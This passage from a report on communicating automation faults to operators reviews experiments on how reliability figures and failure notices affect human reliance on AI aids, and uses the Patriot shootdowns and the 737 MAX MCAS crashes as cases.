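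Even the numerator depends on what is being counted. In Hawley's later account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the system reported a missile that did not exist, so only the Tornado was a misclassified aircraft. Counting only the Tornado gives one in 11, or 9%, with an interval from about 0.2% to 41%. A notice that gives a figure like this should state both numbers and say what they count, because "two of 11 engagements were of friendly aircraft" is much harder to misunderstand than "an 18% error rate".

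### Stating what the trials did not establish

In the invented trials, four errors in 40 steep descents give a rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 24%. The notice should give the counts and the range, because reporting the rate as "10.0%" would suggest more precision than 40 flights can support. If one type of aircraft made all 40 descents on one afternoon, the real uncertainty is wider than the interval, because the descents are closer to repeats of one test than to 40 independent tests.

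A result with no errors needs an interval too. If the developer tries 20 aircraft in some condition and sees no errors, the interval still runs from zero to about 17%. The notice should report this as "no errors in 20 trials" rather than "no known errors", which readers will take to mean that the condition is safe, and which could also describe a condition that nobody has tested. Untested conditions have no figure, so the notice should list them as untested. The overall rate is not a substitute, because the conditions that testers leave out are often the unusual ones.

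The notice must also state the direction of the error. A warning that "the classifier may confuse aircraft and missiles" could mean that friendly aircraft appear as missiles, which gives operators a reason to wait, or that missiles appear as aircraft, which gives them a reason to hurry. If both happen, the notice needs to give both rates, because a warning about only one error will make operators more vulnerable to the other.

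### Experiments on which figure to give

Du and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, at the University of Michigan. They analysed data from 60 students, who each supervised a simulated group of drones. In every ten-second trial, the student had to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair with a joystick and report whether any of four photographs showed a person. An automated detector announced "Danger" when it found a person and was otherwise silent. The student could see only the crosshair or the photographs at one time, and switching between them took half a second, so checking the detector meant neglecting the joystick task.

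Everyone worked with the same two detectors, a poorer one and a better one, for 50 trials each, and the groups differed only in the figures they received. One group of 20 learned the overall accuracy. Another learned the predictive values of an alert and of silence. The third learned the hit rate and the *correct-rejection rate*, which is the share of harmless cases in which the detector stays silent (100% minus the false-alarm rate). All participants practised calculating their figures beforehand and could see them on the screen throughout.

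| Figure given | Poorer detector: figure | Poorer detector: silences left unchecked | Better detector: figure | Better detector: silences left unchecked | Mean score out of 15 (poorer, better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% | 10.6, 12.2 |
| Predictive values (alert, silence) | 54%, 92% | 84% | 78%, 97% | 91% | 11.0, 12.2 |
| Hit rate, correct-rejection rate | 87%, 69% | 38% | 93%, 89% | 60% | 9.9, 11.4 |

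The effect was clearest with the poorer detector. It was right 92% of the time when it stayed silent, and students who knew this mostly didn't check its silences. Students who knew only that the detector was 74% accurate checked about half of them, because the overall figure understated the reliability of silences. It also overstated the reliability of alerts. Students given the hit and correct-rejection rates checked even more silences, perhaps because some of them mistook one of those rates, 69%, for the chance that a silence was right.

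Predictive values and overall accuracy led to higher total scores than hit and correct-rejection rates. The difference between predictive values and overall accuracy was not significant, so the experiment is better evidence against using hit and correct-rejection rates than for using either of the other two in particular. The gain came entirely from the joystick task. The figures made no significant difference to how often students accepted an alert without checking it, or to how accurately they detected people. They helped students decide where to look, but the Patriot crews needed help with a different task, recognising false alerts.

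The benchmark that Du and colleagues used is also questionable. They treated leaving 92% of silences unchecked as ideal if 92% of silences are right, and in the airport example they suggested that the officer need check only 16 bags in every 100 alarms, but the officer doesn't know which 16. If nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, the best policy is usually to check all of them or none, depending on how burdensome a check is and how harmful a miss is. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation from the same university, calculated the best strategy for this drone task and found that it was one of these extremes.

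Schuler also reanalysed the data from Du and colleagues and found that people given predictive values were more likely to treat alerts and silences differently. By the second half of the session with the poorer detector, 14 of these 20 people consistently left silences alone and 11 consistently checked alerts, which is sensible when a detector's silences are much more reliable than its alerts. In the group given hit and correct-rejection rates, the number who consistently checked silences rose from 6 to 11.

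The original experiment did not include a group without a figure. Schuler added one in a new experiment with 78 people, divided equally between no figure, predictive values as percentages, and predictive values as frequencies (a number of cases out of a total). Each person did 100 trials with a detector whose alerts were right 67% of the time and whose silences were right 75% of the time. The figures had no significant effect on total scores. In the first 25 trials, people who received frequencies left 48% of silences unchecked, against 28% for those with no figure. By the end the gap had narrowed to 54% against 42%, and the overall difference was not significant. Schuler interprets this pattern as faster adjustment by people who had a figure. That may be right, but the comparison is a little weaker because the data for the no-figure group came from an earlier experiment.

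Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a simulated combat identification aid, which helps a soldier tell friend from foe. As Du and colleagues describe it, the aid was always right when it identified someone as friendly, but a person it labelled "unknown" might be friendly, hostile or neutral. IFF has the same asymmetry, because a valid reply is good evidence of a friend but a missing reply doesn't show whether the target is friendly. Half the participants learned how often the aid's "unknown" answer could be trusted, which improved their trust in the aid and their reliance on it. In a follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) found that people relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its answer with the reliability figure than when it showed the two separately.

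### Why the results conflict

Du and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because researchers calculated the likelihood of success differently, and so gave people different kinds of figures. Some of the evidence supports this. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants the hit rate, as "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", and found no clear benefit. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) gave people supervising four drones the overall rate of correct identifications, and their performance improved. But Fletcher and colleagues (2017) showed people the likelihood that each sonar return was a real target, which is a predictive value, and they got no better at telling targets from noise. Schuler's second experiment doesn't fit the explanation very well either.

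Feedback probably accounts for part of the difference. In both Michigan experiments, participants found out after every trial whether they had been right, so people without a figure could estimate one themselves. Schuler thinks this is how the no-figure group kept up. An air defence crew can't do the same, because it rarely sees a missile label and may never learn whether the labelled object was really an aircraft.

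The level of reliability matters too. Schuler deliberately chose a detector that was right 70% of the time, close to the threshold of around 70% that the dissertation's review of earlier experiments found. Wickens and Dixon (2007) had separately put the break-even point, below which people did worse with automation than without it, at the same level. An operator who knows that a detector is right 70% of the time still doesn't know whether to follow it. A figure should help more when it clearly favors either following or ignoring the detector.

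These experiments also used far more threats than operators usually meet. Threats appeared in 30% of trials in the study by Du and colleagues and in half of Schuler's, compared with 1% of tracks in the invented example. When threats are common, the hit rate and the predictive value are fairly close, at 93% and 78% for the better Michigan detector. For the invented classifier, where threats are rare, they are 98% and 49%. Confusing the two would do much more harm in the field than in the laboratory, so the experiments may understate how much the choice of figure matters. This is an inference from the arithmetic, which these studies did not test on working operators.

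The argument for giving operators a predictive value for each label is mostly arithmetical, with modest support from experiments. Support for using counts instead of percentages is also modest. Earlier research on reasoning found that people draw more accurate inferences from frequencies, but frequencies did not improve total scores in Schuler's experiment. Experiments in which people learn about a specific weakness rather than a general rate are a separate body of evidence.

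### A figure cannot identify the false label

An operator cannot use a predictive value to identify which labels are wrong. The operator also needs what Schuler calls *alarm validity information*, which is evidence about the particular alarm, such as a photograph, a video feed or a look in person. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), which Schuler reviews, people simulating work in a chemical plant's control room ignored many alarms when most were false and they had no way to check. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. They began ignoring alarms again when their other work became heavier.

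Schuler's own results were less encouraging. When only 18% or 33% of alerts were right, people ignored many of them even though they could have looked at the photographs. Schuler notes that checking was more burdensome for participants than intended. If checking is slow, telling operators that most of a system's warnings are false will lead some of them to stop responding to warnings, including the true ones. A deployer should find out how long the check takes before publishing a low predictive value.

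### Learning reliability from experience

Chen et al. (2016) point out that people's perception of a system's reliability usually differs from its actual reliability, so even experienced operators may need figures to know how far to trust it. Chen et al. also distinguish reliability that people experience from reliability described to them, because research on decision-making has repeatedly found that the two lead to different choices.

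Schuler describes two studies by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified vessels with an automated aid and had to judge its reliability as they went. In the 2022 study, their use of the aid rose slowly when it improved and fell more sharply when it got worse. In the 2023 study, people at first used the aid too little and were slow to adjust.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examines the sensitivity and calibration of people's reliability estimates. Estimates are *sensitive* if they rise and fall with the system's real reliability, and *calibrated* if they are at the right level. Someone who rates a 90% reliable system at 70% and an 80% reliable system at 60% is sensitive but badly calibrated. The study varied how much exposure people had to the system and how noticeable its errors were.

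Both factors would make it harder for an air defence crew to notice the fault. In the invented example, the classifier makes about five false missile labels in 505 tracks, and a crew may see none of them in one shift. Most of those errors would also be inconspicuous, because if the operator holds fire, the aircraft lands and perhaps nobody mentions the label again. A crew could easily go for months without noticing a fault that affects one steep descent in ten.

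### Two notices for the same fault

Here is a poor notice about the invented classifier:

> **Track classifier performance advisory.** The classifier is 99% accurate, but accuracy may be lower for some flight profiles. Operators should stay alert and use their judgement when interpreting labels.

The statement is true, but the operator will probably read 99% as the chance that a missile label is right, when the real figure may be 49%. "Some flight profiles" does not identify steep descents, "lower" gives no direction, and "remain vigilant" is not an action anyone can take at a particular moment.

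A better notice for the same fault might read:

> The classifier sometimes labels a friendly aircraft "missile" when the aircraft descends steeply, for example on its return to the airfield. In trials it mislabelled 4 of 40 friendly aircraft in steep descent and 1 of 460 others. Forty descents is a small trial, so the true rate for steep descents could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. Nobody has tested the classifier on helicopters or under jamming. It also labels about 2 in 100 missiles "aircraft". If we track 5 missiles and 500 friendly aircraft, expect about 10 missile labels, about 5 of them false. In a heavy attack with 50 missiles, expect about 54 missile labels, again with about 5 false. Look at the track's history. If the track flew level at an aircraft's speed before the label appeared, suspect this fault. If radar first detected the track already descending, you cannot use its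 history to check the label. Real missiles descend steeply too, so do not dismiss a label because of the descent alone. If you suspect this fault, carry out the response plan issued with this notice. Report every suspected case to the chief of operations, who will review this notice in six months or at the next software release, whichever comes first.

The figures in the second paragraph assume that 40 of the 500 aircraft descend steeply, as in the trials. A unit beside a runway would need its own figures.

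This is too long for an operator to read while a missile symbol is on the screen. It belongs in a briefing, and a line such as "Steep descent: 'missile' may be a friendly. Check track history." is enough for the console. The chief of operations also can't issue the longer text yet, because it refers to a response plan that hasn't been entered in the record for this fault.

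## Whether telling operators improves their decisions

An accurate notice about a risk may not improve operators' decisions. Operators can accept system output that is wrong (*over-reliance*) or reject output that is right (*under-reliance*). A notice succeeds if operators reject more of the wrong output without also rejecting more of the right output.

A notice can change which errors a crew makes without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose the invented air defence classifier produces ten missile labels, five for real missiles and five for friendly aircraft, and the crew accepts them all. Five of the crew's decisions are wrong. A notice then makes the crew suspicious, but they can't tell which labels are false, so they reject half of them at random. On average they now fire on 2.5 friendly aircraft instead of five, but they also let 2.5 missiles through. They are still wrong five times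 in ten, so a count of correct decisions would not show the change.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a milder case of errors cancelling out. Accuracy was about 66% in all three groups of participants. People who saw predicted outcomes alongside the AI's recommendations overrode only 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 38% in the other two groups, but they made up for it by accepting more of the right ones.

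People can make more correct decisions overall while getting worse at catching an AI's errors. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. More detailed advice with explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. The whole gain came from people accepting more of the right advice. They corrected wrong advice in 8.9% of all trials, down from 10.9%, so they caught about 36% of the AI's errors instead of 44%.

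### Measuring both errors

Researchers still rely heavily on overall accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance, and only eight measured under-reliance. Some experiments also counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but neither count shows whether the AI was right.

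Ten of the 22 used a more informative pair of measures, both of which require people to answer before and after they see the AI's advice.

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person keeps the right answer.

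In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people to make meal decisions for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people kept 109 of the 203 answers they had initially got right and abandoned 94, so relative self-reliance was 54%. When the suggestion was right, they corrected 200 of the 481 answers they had initially got wrong, so relative AI reliance was 42%. The group followed bad advice too readily and good advice not readily enough. A notice that only lowered their trust in the AI would probably have raised relative self-reliance but reduced relative AI reliance.

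A deployer could not calculate these two measures from ordinary operations, because an air defence crew usually sees the label before forming its own view. The deployer could still run crews through recorded or simulated tracks and count the false labels they accept and the correct labels they reject.

### Notices about known weak spots

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested notices about specific AI failures. They recruited 225 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each person 30 items from one of three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, sorting satellite images into ten types of scene, or identifying ten species of bird. For each task, 25 people worked unaided, 25 saw an AI's answer, and 25 saw the AI's answer plus a notice whenever an item belonged to a type the AI handled badly.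 The researchers later excluded 16 people, mostly for failing an attention check.

The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could choose its errors in advance. It was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak subgroup and one of five in the other. The researchers told everyone who had the AI that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the items they saw. The notices for hotel reviews followed the pattern "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The notices for images gave the rate at which the AI confused two named classes.

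| Task | Weak subgroups | Accuracy over all 30 items | Accuracy on the weak subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher with AI and notices than unaided, but below the AI's own score | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
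| Birds | Cactus and house wrens; red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | Higher with AI and notices than unaided, and above the AI's own score | Woodpeckers: higher with notices than with AI alone. Wrens: no significant difference |

People with notices did not score significantly higher overall than people who had the AI without notices in any task. The overall results therefore show that an AI with notices can be better than no AI, but not that the notices helped. The best evidence for the notices comes from the results on woodpeckers. People who had the AI without notices did worse on woodpeckers than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes, and the notices removed that loss.

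Cabrera and colleagues think the notices worked in two ways. People corrected failures that a notice pointed out, as with the woodpeckers, and relied more on the AI for items without a notice. The extra reliance was a surprise, and they suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into a few recognisable types. Accepting more of its other answers was sensible here, since 95% of them were right.

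The authors call this extra reliance the more consistent of the two effects, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. On the ordinary items, they report significant differences between people with and without the AI, but not between people with and without notices. If the effect is real, it is also a risk, because a crew that has a list of known failure points may trust the system more in every condition that isn't on the list, including untested ones.

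The notices did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they would use it again. This is some reassurance for deployers who fear that disclosing failures will ruin confidence in their systems.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong, but not which answer is right

The hotel review notices did not improve decisions on the reviews they described. Cabrera and colleagues think this was because people knew that the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. Unaided participants judged only 56% of reviews correctly, so someone who disregarded the AI's answer was close to guessing.

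Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a notice appeared would have got seven of those ten reviews right, compared with three for accepting it. The participants had the figures to work this out but mostly did not act on them. A notice that added "choose the other answer" might have helped more, but the experiment did not include one.

The woodpecker notice gave the likely alternative, so the participant could look at the photograph again with that in mind. The wren notice took the same form but had no significant benefit, perhaps because laypeople find wrens harder to tell apart. With satellite images, unaided people were right about 90% of the time, and people with the AI corrected its errors without any prompting. So a notice helped with known failures only where people could work out the right answer but did not already suspect a mistake.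 Like the people judging hotel reviews, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no way to work out the right answer.

Cabrera and colleagues designed their notices to meet three criteria:

- **Actionable**: the notice suggests both whether to override the AI and what to do instead.
- **Simple**: it is short and easy to remember.
- **Significant**: it concerns behaviour that is common or has serious consequences.

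These criteria came from earlier research. One experiment found that people given more detail about a model became worse at detecting its errors, and studies of *alert fatigue* found that people start to ignore messages that appear constantly. Cabrera and colleagues did not compare notices that met the criteria with notices that didn't, so their experiment is only indirect evidence for the criteria. It supports the first criterion best, because the hotel review notices were not actionable.

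In an unplanned analysis, they also looked for signs of learning. In the satellite and bird tasks, people with notices started out more accurate than people who had only the AI. In the review and bird tasks, people with notices improved significantly over the 30 items. Notices may therefore help most when operators are new to a system and have not yet discovered its weaknesses.

### Disclosure that leads to under-reliance

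People who learn about a system's weaknesses may stop using it even when they should use it. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) gave 234 people two batches of ten hotel reviews, with an AI that was right on eight in each batch. Between the batches, three of the four groups practised finding the AI's errors on eight other reviews and got feedback after each one. The researchers expected this practice to help people judge when to rely on the AI.

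The accuracy of those three groups fell from 67% to 63%. Relative AI reliance fell from 38% to 30%, so people became less willing to take good advice. Relative self-reliance also fell, from 64% to 61%, so they were no better at resisting bad advice. Relative AI reliance fell most, from 43% to 29%, in the group that saw the AI's worst work first. He and colleagues warn against giving users a bad first impression.

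This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove harm. The changes did not differ significantly between the four groups, and one of those groups had worked through the same eight reviews without feedback. Participants also underrated the AI from the start, guessing that it had been right on about six of the first ten reviews.

The design of the exercise may explain some of the decline. The AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the others, so anyone who took the practice as a fair sample would have trusted the AI too little. A briefing that covers only failures could mislead a crew in the same way, unless it also includes how often the system is right.

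The exercise also taught the general lesson that the AI's advice and explanations can be wrong, whereas Cabrera and colleagues tied each notice to a specific type of item. A crew that has been warned about steep descents can limit its suspicion to them, but a crew that has heard only that the classifier makes mistakes has no reason to doubt one label more than another.

### A low accuracy figure can still increase reliance

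Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, cite a finding that people rely on an AI more whenever they are told its accuracy, even if the stated accuracy is no better than chance. If that were generally true, a deployer could not warn operators by giving them a low accuracy figure.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested whether telling people a classifier's accuracy improved their judgments of hotel reviews. The classifier was right 87% of the time, and unaided people were right 51% of the time, about chance. People who saw the classifier's answers reached 62%, and those who were also told that it was 87% accurate reached 75%. Other groups saw the same answers with a false claim that the accuracy was 70%, 60% or 50%. They relied on the classifier only a little less as the claimed figure fell,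 and people who were told 50% still followed it more than people who saw no figure.

Cao and colleagues' summary is a little too broad. When Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the classifier roughly 10% less and no longer differed significantly from people who saw no accuracy figure. The result also comes from a single task. Because the classifier was actually right 87% of the time, the extra reliance made people more accurate, which would not have happened with a classifier no better than chance.

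Giving operators a bare percentage may be risky. A crew that reads "missile labels are right 49% of the time" might accept more of them than a crew with no figure, because a number makes the system sound well tested. Counts such as "5 out of 10" look safer, though the experimental support for them is modest.

### Telling people to be careful

Many warnings ask operators to be more careful without saying where the automation fails. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a University of Western Australia study, tested such a message on people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, the message told them to take their time and carefully check the information on the display. It did not improve how accurately they used the advice. Greater *transparency*, meaning a display that reveals more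 about the automation, improved accuracy and decision times and lowered reported workload.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although it had only 18 people in each group. Showing people the AI's confidence in its answer significantly improved their accuracy, but asking them questions that prompted them to reflect on the AI's suggestion did not. Chen and colleagues suspect that these questions may even have lowered performance by adding effort.

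A system can force people to slow down instead of asking them to. Cao and colleagues cite experiments in which delaying the AI's suggestion, or slowing the decision, significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong recommendations. A delay might help a radiologist, but it would not help an air defence crew with ten seconds to decide.

The experiments by Lai and Tan and by Cabrera and colleagues used a simple text classifier and a mock-up. Researchers have since studied language models, whose wrong answers can sound as fluent and confident as their right ones. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this work in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they examined. In one trial, the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its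 diagnostic advice. In another, interventions that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods they read.

Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A warning may make people sceptical without changing whether they check the answer or rely on it. Most of the experiments measured only reliance, so when a warning failed, the results usually can't show whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but did not check, or checked and missed the error.

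At least one result supports general warnings. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three changes to a language model's advice on two difficult tasks. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen improved appropriate reliance on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, without significantly slowing people down. Highlighting uncertain words in the advice and withholding the direct answer each reduced only over-reliance, and both took people longer. The disclaimer's benefit did not extend to the other task, so this result isn't a safe basis for putting a general warning on every console.

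Blanchard and colleagues consider notices about where an AI tends to fail more promising, but call the evidence limited. It is even more limited than they report, because they wrongly credit Cabrera and colleagues with finding improvements in all three tasks.

### From crowd workers to trained crews

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The range of tasks is also narrow. Lai and Tan, He and colleagues, and Cabrera and colleagues in one of their three tasks all used the same collection of 1,600 Chicago hotel reviews, on which unaided people do little better than chance. Trained operators usually know their own task far better. Notices may help them less, if they already spot more failures unprompted, or more, if they are better at finding the right answer once a notice has raised a doubt.

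Other differences made the notices in Cabrera's experiment easier to use than most real ones. They appeared beside the item at the moment of decision, while a crew may have read a bulletin weeks earlier. The AI was wrong on seven of the ten items that carried a notice, so participants who distrusted it on those items were usually right. With the invented classifier, about half of the missile labels on steep descents may be right, so a crew that distrusted them would be right less often. Participants could also take as long as they liked. Some apparently took breaks, and response times varied too much for the researchers to draw conclusions from them.

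The stakes also differ. A crowd worker loses little by misjudging a hotel review, but an operator may believe that rejecting a missile label will get the crew killed. Cao and colleagues saw a hint of how stakes affect decisions in their skin cancer screening task, where participants preferred to risk a false alarm rather than miss a cancer, and this influenced when they followed the AI. Air defence crews who fear a missed missile more than a false label might keep accepting missile labels after a warning, even if they believed the warning.

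These experiments are therefore better evidence of what a notice needs than of how much it will help. Their failures probably apply to trained crews more reliably than their successes do. A crew with better cues than a hotel review offers might succeed where the crowd workers did not. But the crowd workers had no time limit and had the notice on the same screen, and they still could not use the warning to reach the right answer. A crew with equally poor cues and ten seconds to decide is unlikely to do so.

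## Why operators who were warned still could not act

An accurate notice prevents harm only if the operator who received it then does all of the following:

1. Recalls the notice, perhaps weeks after reading it.
2. Notices the cue among everything else that is happening.
3. Recognises the fault.
4. Chooses an action.
5. Has the authority to take it.
6. Finishes it in time.
7. Gets the intended result.

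*Understanding Human Management of Automation Errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2014) divides the handling of an automation error into detecting, understanding and correcting it. Noticing the cue is detection, recognising the fault is understanding, and everything from choosing an action onwards is correction. Operators who have had a notice must recall it before any of these steps.

If each of the seven steps independently succeeded nine times in ten, the whole sequence would succeed only 48% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because an alarm that frightens a crew can impair their memory, attention and judgement together. Clearer wording can help only with the first few steps. It can't give operators the authority or time to act, or make an ineffective action work.

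In March 2019 an airliner crashed after a fault that the American regulator had described to airlines four months earlier. Its crew had taken the main action in the regulator's procedure.

### A function that pilots did not know about

The Boeing 737 MAX is a version of the 737 with larger engines. During development, Boeing found that the engines and their casings pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. To help counter this, Boeing added the *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also move the stabiliser, which they call *trimming*, so they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

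The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original design of MCAS. The system operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps (wing panels that crews extend for take-off and landing) fully retracted. A high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors could set it off. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could trim the nose down for about ten seconds at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse this with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS started again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they had to set two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim motor. They then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

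MCAS was largely unknown to pilots before the first crash, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Under the assumptions in Boeing's safety assessment, they hardly needed to know about it. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise uncommanded stabiliser movement, could counter it with the normal controls without a special procedure, and would act immediately to relieve the force on the column. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing checklist. Boeing therefore classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

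Boeing tested how pilots would respond to an MCAS failure by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. In flight, a false sensor reading that triggers MCAS also sets off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and makes the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. Boeing simulated none of these additional effects, so its tests could not show whether pilots would know which problem to deal with first.

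The first crew known to have encountered the fault survived it. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, the pilots countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, by the NTSB's account, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for control pressure. The account does not include any report from him of the automatic trimming, which the next crew most needed to know about.

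The next crew took off in the same aircraft on 29 October and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. During the flight, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes and then retracted them. After that, they countered MCAS with electric trim more than 20 times in six minutes, the last few times only partly. A crew who knew that MCAS doesn't operate with the flaps extended would have had a good reason to leave them out.

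### What the notices said and omitted

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin, *Uncommanded Nose Down Stabilizer Trim Due to Erroneous Angle of Attack*, whose stated purpose was to emphasise the existing runaway stabiliser checklist. According to The Air Current's *Boeing nearing 737 Max fleet bulletin on AOA warning*, Boeing warned that the stabiliser could reach its full nose-down position unless pilots countered it and disconnected the trim system.

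A day later, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018), which gave airlines three days to add a procedure to their flight manuals. If the stabiliser moved without being commanded and the crew saw any of nine listed signs of a false sensor reading, they were to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The signs included the stick shaker, disagreeing speeds, increasing control forces and an autopilot that would not engage.

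This was much better than a warning to be careful. Nine days after the crash, pilots had a condition to watch for, cues for recognizing it and a specific action to take. But the FAA did not name MCAS, mention the flaps, give instructions on speed or engine thrust, or say how quickly the crew had to act.

The procedure's most serious weakness was that it did not tell pilots to relieve all the force on the column with electric trim before cutting out the motor. It told them to use electric trim "as required", and a note at the end said only that it "can be used" to relieve the force before cutout. The FAA also did not warn pilots that if they cut out the motor too early, they might not be able to finish trimming by hand.

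Another problem was that several of the cues already called for other procedures. The stick shaker calls for the stall recovery procedure, and disagreeing speeds call for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist. With the flaps still out, a crew would get those cues without any unwanted trim, so the new procedure would not yet apply.

The FAA described the directive as interim action. The version for the official record, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), estimated that revising the manual would take one hour of work and cost $85 per aircraft. It included no cost for training, and according to Aviation Week, pilots received instructions but no formal training.

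### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019 a 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Shortly after lift-off, the captain's angle-of-attack sensor began reading about 59 degrees higher than the first officer's, and the captain's stick shaker started. The fullest account of what the crew did next comes from the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, which took part in the Ethiopian investigation.

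Warnings that the speeds and altitudes disagreed appeared within seconds. The flight recorder did not capture them, but calculations and a simulator confirmed them. Neither pilot mentioned the warnings, and the BEA thinks the pilots most probably never saw them. The captain tried to engage the autopilot, but it would not engage, which was also one of the FAA's nine signs. After a second failure he asked "What's going on?" and got no answer. His third attempt worked, but the autopilot also used the false data. It lowered the nose to reach a minimum speed that was wrongly set above the aircraft's limit of 340 knots, and disconnected after 33 seconds. The engines stayed at take-off thrust because the sensor damage also kept the automatic throttle from changing mode.

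Once the flaps were in, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 (lower numbers mean more nose-down). The captain pulled on the column with 100 to 125 pounds of force, which kept the aircraft nearly level, but he used electric trim for only two seconds. MCAS started again. This time he trimmed for nine seconds, which fully countered the second movement but left nearly all of the first in place.

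The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and set them to cutout. This was the correct action under the FAA's directive, but the stabiliser was at 2.3 units, the captain was still pulling with 80 pounds of force, and the aircraft was flying at 332 knots. Cutting out the motor stopped MCAS but also removed the quickest way to reverse the stabiliser movement it had caused.

The only remaining way to move the stabiliser was the hand wheel, and the crew could not move it far enough with that. Air presses harder on the tail as speed rises, and the aircraft accelerated to between 360 and 375 knots with no reduction in thrust. The BEA concludes that excessive speed and insufficient trim together made the forces on both the column and the wheel unmanageable. It adds that the physical effort probably reduced the crew's ability to think about anything else.

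The recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, which means the switches were no longer in cutout. The FAA's directive had told crews to leave them there, but this crew had already found that trimming by hand did not work. Five seconds after the inputs, MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people aboard died.

The crew thought of the cutout switches, so they may have remembered the notice, but the older checklist also included those switches. It is therefore hard to tell how much the notice helped them. The airline had sent the information about MCAS only through a tablet system called Logipad, and the BEA found that the airline could not use Logipad to check that pilots had read and understood the information.

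### How fast Boeing expected pilots to react

The FAA guidance behind Boeing's assessment assumes that a pilot "will take immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces. The passage that the NTSB quotes does not define "immediate" in seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, the first nose-down movement by MCAS lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim about three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it started. Until then he was pulling on the column. The intervals that the NTSB and the BEA give add up to roughly half a minute between the start of that first movement and the crew setting the cutout switches.

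| What Boeing assumed | Lion Air flight before the crash | Lion Air crash | Ethiopian Airlines crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots recognise the unwanted trim and relieve the force at once | Countered several movements before noticing that the trim was automatic | Countered more than 20 movements, the last few only partly | Began to trim after about 12 seconds, for 2 seconds |
| Pilots follow the runaway stabiliser procedure | Set the cutout switches, reversed this once, then left them set | Went on using electric trim | Set the cutout switches after about half a minute, with the nose still trimmed far down |

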